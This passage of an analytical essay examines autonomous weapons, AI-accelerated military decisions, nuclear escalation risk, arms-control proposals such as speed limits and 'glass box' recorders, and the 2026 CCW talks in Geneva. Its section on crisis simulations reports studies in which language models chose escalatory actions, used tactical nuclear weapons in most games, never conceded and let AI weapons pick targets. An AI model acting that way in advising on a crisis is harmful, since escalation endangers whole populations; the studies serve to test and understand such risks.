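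Horowitz concedes much of this. If conventional war becomes fast enough, he writes, leaders may fear that they will lose before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt a policy of launching as soon as they receive a warning, or authorise commanders in advance to launch. He responds that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat. Such planning helps if the defeat is real, but it doesn't help a president judge whether the software's reports of defeat are correct.

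SIPRI is more worried than Horowitz, although its analysis relies on reasoning rather than new data. It also explains why the same software may be more dangerous in some countries than in others. Russia and the United States keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes, while China and India usually store their warheads separately from the launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover an error. In Russia, France and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a collective decision.

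Horowitz and SIPRI both stress the importance of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz expects countries that are sure they could retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to take them. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. If both are right, the United States and Russia have the least need to launch quickly, but they are also among the countries best prepared to do so.

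### Crisis simulations

Horowitz admits that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter. Researchers have tried to gather it by simulating crises. SIPRI cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues for the claim that language models choose more escalatory options than people, but that study tested only models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and asked them to advise the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan.

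In the first round, each team recommended how an aircraft carrier group should use a new AI weapon against a crowd of small Chinese vessels. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

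The accuracy of the weapon and the training of its crew had no measurable effect on what the experts recommended. This doesn't fit Horowitz's expectation that professionals will be more careful with unreliable systems, though an experiment with 48 teams could miss a small effect. China's behaviour did affect their choices, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that restraint by one side can still matter after an accident. But the teams knew that the weapon had malfunctioned, while in a real crisis the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe that.

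Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models play the same game, 80 times for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three chose more often than the experts to hold fire until someone shot at them, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets. Whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A general who used such a model to predict how different leaders would react could therefore be badly misled.

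*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used newer models and no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model made a concession, and when one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

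Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. The opponent could not tell that this was unintended. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent action that an accident escalated. It had chosen a nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other, so the accidents worsened situations that were already extreme.

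In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This does not support Schörnig's argument about speed, because the deadline only limited the number of turns. The model did not have to think any faster on the last turn than on the first. It did face a last chance to avoid defeat, which can destabilise a crisis regardless of machine speed. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects. The rules encouraged escalation too, because the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory.

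Neither experiment varied how much time the players had to decide, so neither tests the acceleration loop. To test it directly, researchers could put similar teams of officers through the same crisis with the same data, give half of the teams five minutes for each decision and the rest an hour, and count how many ordered an attack. If some of the hurried teams also had software to summarise the data, the researchers could see whether the software helped them to spot a false alarm, as Horowitz hopes, or made them more likely to believe it, as Schörnig fears.

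## Slowing war down by agreement

In 2018 Schörnig wanted governments to redouble their efforts to negotiate a ban on LAWS. He thought they would probably succeed only if they brought in the industry representatives who had spoken out against such weapons, because the diplomats needed technical expertise. "It would be worth a try," he wrote. Four years later he and Alwardt still considered a complete ban desirable, but thought it might be unachievable for now and were prepared to accept restrictions instead.

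Little had happened in Geneva in the meantime to encourage them. In 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven principles, including the principle that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The German foreign ministry saw the principles as a stepping stone, while critics called them vague and redundant.

Alwardt and Schörnig also had a more general reason to lower their expectations. They want preventive arms control, in which states agree on limits before anyone develops or fields a weapon, but they concede that this has rarely worked. They cite the political scientist Harald Müller, who observed in 1996 that planners will not give up a new weapon before they can tell what it is worth. By then, it is usually too late for prevention.

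### Deceleration and human control

Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons start from meaningful human control, which means that an operator has the information an attack depends on, knows what the weapon will do and can take responsibility for the result. Diplomats like the concept because a treaty based on it would describe what people must do, without defining autonomy or listing forbidden machines. The United States prefers the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement".

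Alwardt and Schörnig want arms control to aim first at deceleration, the deliberate slowing of military decisions and operations, with human control as "a welcome consequence". A rule that an officer must understand each attack has little effect if the officer has only three seconds to review it. Some earlier arms control measures were also meant to cause delay. Limits on the number of troops in a region, for example, mean that an army has to move extra forces in before it can launch a surprise attack, and its neighbours will probably notice.

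Their model is the de-alerting of nuclear weapons. A missile with its warhead attached can be launched soon after a warning. If the warhead is stored separately, a crew first has to fetch it, mount it and prepare the missile. This gives the government time to find out whether the warning was false, even if the officer on duty panics.

The delay from de-alerting makes an accidental launch less likely, but in a crisis it may set off a race between rivals to reassemble their missiles, because the one that finishes first has a brief chance to strike an enemy that cannot yet reply. Both sides can avoid this race if they have other forces, such as submarines, that can always retaliate.

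For conventional weapons, Alwardt and Schörnig suggest that a treaty could set binding speed limits for certain military actions. They want states to artificially slow time-critical procedures wherever automated weapons are involved, and to take no military action on the basis of untested, purely computer-generated recommendations. The last rule would apply to a crewed frigate as well as to a drone, so it covers more of what Schörnig fears than a ban on LAWS would. But they do not say how long any delay should be or when it should start. Software is also harder to slow than a missile, because mounting a warhead always takes time, while a delay in software has to be programmed and can be deleted just as easily.

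Their most unusual argument for putting speed first is about drugs and brain implants. Suppose an implant lets an officer assess a target in 5 seconds instead of 60. The officer still understands the situation and makes the decision, so the weapon remains under meaningful human control. But the rival has 55 fewer seconds to react and as much reason to hurry as if a computer had made the assessment. A treaty that required only human control would allow this, but one that limited speed would not.

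The example is speculative, but it shows that a state could satisfy one aim while violating the other. It is also hard to reconcile with Alwardt and Schörnig's claim that enforcing human control "will necessarily slow down military action". Human control keeps war slower than the fastest machines would make it, but that may still be too fast.

They have two further objections to meaningful human control. States would have to define "meaningful" instead of "autonomy", which may be no easier, and pilots may already lack such control. Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how air forces choose targets, found that a pilot on a bombing mission typically does not confirm the target by eye, because other people and systems have done much of the finding and tracking.

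Sauer defends the concept by arguing that there is "no one-size-fits-all standard" and that the control people need depends on the circumstances. A crew defending a ship against missiles on the open sea could leave more to software than soldiers in a town full of civilians could. He also thinks the controllability of weapons is arguably already an emerging norm, since all the states in Geneva seem to accept some form of human control. In 2017, Rosert saw a general legal principle of human control as a way out of the deadlock.

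This answers Ekelhof well but gives an inspector little to measure. A speed limit is easier to check, since an inspector can measure how long an officer had to decide but not how well the officer understood the situation. However, the right limit also depends on the circumstances. A minute may be plenty for deciding whether to search a suspicious vessel and far too long for stopping a missile. Alwardt and Schörnig would therefore face much the same argument as Sauer about which standard applies where.

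### Permitted and prohibited uses

Alwardt and Schörnig's other proposal is a "whitelist" of situations in which states may use autonomous weapons under specific directives. Their examples are perimeter defence in a clearly defined battlefield environment and air combat against other uncrewed systems. The proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons in cities and other highly dynamic environments, in situations where they would destabilise a crisis, and for the targeted killing of people. The same list would apply to every state, and others would have to be able to monitor compliance.

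A navy could probably keep Phalanx under these rules, which makes them easier to accept than a ban. They would also meet many of the humanitarian objections, since the permitted weapons would mostly destroy machines.

On security grounds, however, it is odd to permit combat between uncrewed aircraft. Altmann and Sauer's flash war begins with a fight between uncrewed swarms. That first exchange need not kill anyone, but Alwardt and Schörnig themselves insist that the danger does not depend on whether a weapon is lethal. They could reply that the ban on crisis-destabilising uses takes priority, but then the same air patrol would be legal in calm periods and illegal in a crisis, and each government would decide for itself whether there was a crisis. It would be safer to allow such combat only once a war has begun, or only in areas far from a rival's forces.

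### Why verification is difficult

Verification is difficult because an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software. An inspector might be able to tell them apart by reading the code, but few air forces would show a rival how their weapons choose targets, and the owner could install different code an hour after the inspector left.

Alwardt and Schörnig admit that nobody has solved this problem. They think states that want limits will not accept them without verification, while opponents use the lack of it as an excuse. They therefore call for much more work on verification, with more computer scientists taking part.

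The most concrete idea they discuss comes from a 2013 paper by Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud, who proposed a "glass box", a recorder similar to the one in an airliner. It is meant to show whether a person controlled a particular attack, and would work as follows:

1. States agree on a recorder, and an international body certifies it.
2. Each state installs one in all its uncrewed weapon systems.
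3. The box records details of each operation, including telemetry, the stream of data that a machine transmits about its position and condition.
4. The state that owns the weapon stores the recordings.
5. If another government doubts that a person was in control, international inspectors analyse the recording.

The owner might edit an embarrassing recording before handing it over. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, offers some protection because any change to the file produces a different code. If inspectors receive the code immediately after an attack, they can check later whether the file is the original, and the owner can keep its contents secret until then.

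Even a perfect recording could show only that an operator sent a command, not whether that person understood the situation or just pressed a button whenever a prompt appeared. It also could not prove that the weapon was unable to attack without a command, since the owner might turn on that ability only in wartime. A state could also build some drones without the box. Inspections after an attack may deter cheating, but they would come too late to stop a flash war.

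The glass box would also miss the danger that Schörnig stresses most, because it sits in uncrewed weapons and not in the command posts where officers rely on software to understand what is happening. It could, however, help to enforce a speed limit. If it recorded when a target appeared on the operator's screen and when the operator approved the attack, inspectors could calculate the time between the two. They could then catch a state that had given its operators no time to think, though they still would not know whether operators had used the time they were given.

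AI may make inspections easier. In 2018 Schörnig expected it to detect treaty violations faster and more accurately, and so to deter cheating. He suggested it could search trade data for signs that weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and help ground-penetrating radar find landmines. A 2026 PRIF Blog article also describes opportunities for verification in new technology, but says arms control is "at best, in a coma". It attributes this mainly to politics, but adds that innovation cycles for drones have shrunk from years to weeks, so negotiators may be drafting rules for machines that armies have already replaced.

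Some of this work may not require treaties. CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), an announcement from a research network that includes PRIF, presents a study that covers verification "with and without treaties" because few agreements with formal inspections are left. Governments and researchers could use AI to watch for dangerous activity even when a state has not agreed to inspections.

These uses help least with autonomous weapons, however. A program can search trade data for the specialised equipment used in nuclear plants, but the parts of an autonomous drone are ordinary electronics that millions of people buy. AI would be more useful for searching the recordings from thousands of glass boxes for attacks in which the operator approved targets suspiciously fast, since human inspectors could never watch them all in full. States would first have to accept the boxes.

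### Would states give up speed?

Alwardt and Schörnig doubt that armed forces would go back to slow human decisions in areas they have already automated. They use this as an argument against meaningful human control, but it is at least as strong an argument against their own plan, which directly requires slowness.

Missile defence is the hardest case. In the earlier example of the acceleration loop, the rival's new missiles arrive in 80 seconds, and the defender needs 50 seconds to detect them and give the order to respond. No government would sign a treaty that obliged people to spend another 60 seconds on the assessment, because the defender could not respond until 110 seconds had passed, half a minute after the missiles hit.

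It would make more sense to slow the attacker. If both sides moved their launchers back to one and a half times the distance, missiles of the same speed would take 120 seconds to arrive, leaving the defender 10 seconds to spare even with a full human assessment. Satellites can also watch for launchers more easily than inspectors can read code. But limiting where states put their weapons would not help when warships or aircraft meet at close range.

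States could also treat defence and retaliation differently. A ship may have to shoot down a missile within seconds, but its government rarely has to bomb the port it was fired from that quickly. States could leave interception to machines, in line with the exemption for perimeter defence, and agree on a delay before they attack the other side's territory. This is probably the most realistic version of deceleration because a government would give up much less protection in return for time to discover a mistake. The states whose haste is most dangerous, those that fear losing their own missiles if they wait, would find the delay hardest to accept.

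Horowitz suggests a more modest alternative, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules of conduct for the US and Soviet navies without reducing their fleets. The navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop aiming weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks and to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Officers from both sides met every year to go through complaints. A version for autonomous systems might require states to explain in advance how an uncrewed vessel reacts when another ship comes close, or to report a malfunction at once.

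Such an agreement would address one cause of accidental war, the risk that a government misreads a rival's machine. Crews could often see whether the other side was complying, so inspectors would not need to read any software. States would also find it much easier to sign, since they would not have to give up any weapons or reaction time. For the same reason, it would do nothing to stop the acceleration loop. It could still complement slower decisions because, according to PRIF Blog, crisis stability depends on both time and communication.

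### The talks in Geneva

The CCW states have instead been arguing about whether to negotiate legal rules for autonomous weapons at all. Early on 21 November 2026, after their review conference ran overnight past its scheduled end, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law. A group of government experts is to report back in 2028. According to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

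In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text shrank. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody there really seemed to understand. During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone.

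Russia was the most open opponent. In 2018 it had called a ban premature because the technology was still too uncertain. This time it objected to the agenda on the first day, and because the CCW decides by consensus, the other 127 parties had to continue informally. Løvold reports that Russia's chief delegate claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept any negotiations.

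The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on accounts by Politico and NPR. It would rather leave each state to impose its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It later gave a narrow definition of the weapons it considers unacceptable, such as ones that nobody can switch off once they have started, so a ban on these terms would restrict it very little. Stanciuc's list of governments that resisted binding rules includes the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel, but not China.

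When Alwardt and Schörnig wrote, Germany favoured a political declaration without legal force. In October 2026 it joined about 50 states that asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. But at the conference a month later, according to Stanciuc, it backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. That put Schörnig's own government close to the compromise that left the legal question open.

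Security arguments seem largely untested in Geneva. The new mandate refers to humanitarian law, and during the conference the Red Cross (ICRC) again urged states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to preserve meaningful human control. Alwardt and Schörnig could say that the diplomats are still having the wrong debate. But a delegation that rejects the word "negotiate" would presumably also reject it in talks about speed limits.

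In 2022 Alwardt and Schörnig suggested a new forum outside the CCW, and many campaigners now want to leave the CCW too. Løvold writes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. But the two sides have nearly opposite reasons for leaving. Campaigners hope to escape the great powers' veto, as they did with the 1997 landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Alwardt and Schörnig want a forum where those powers will discuss stability. A treaty without them might still make it disreputable to let machines kill people, but it would not give anyone more time to think in a crisis between the United States and China.
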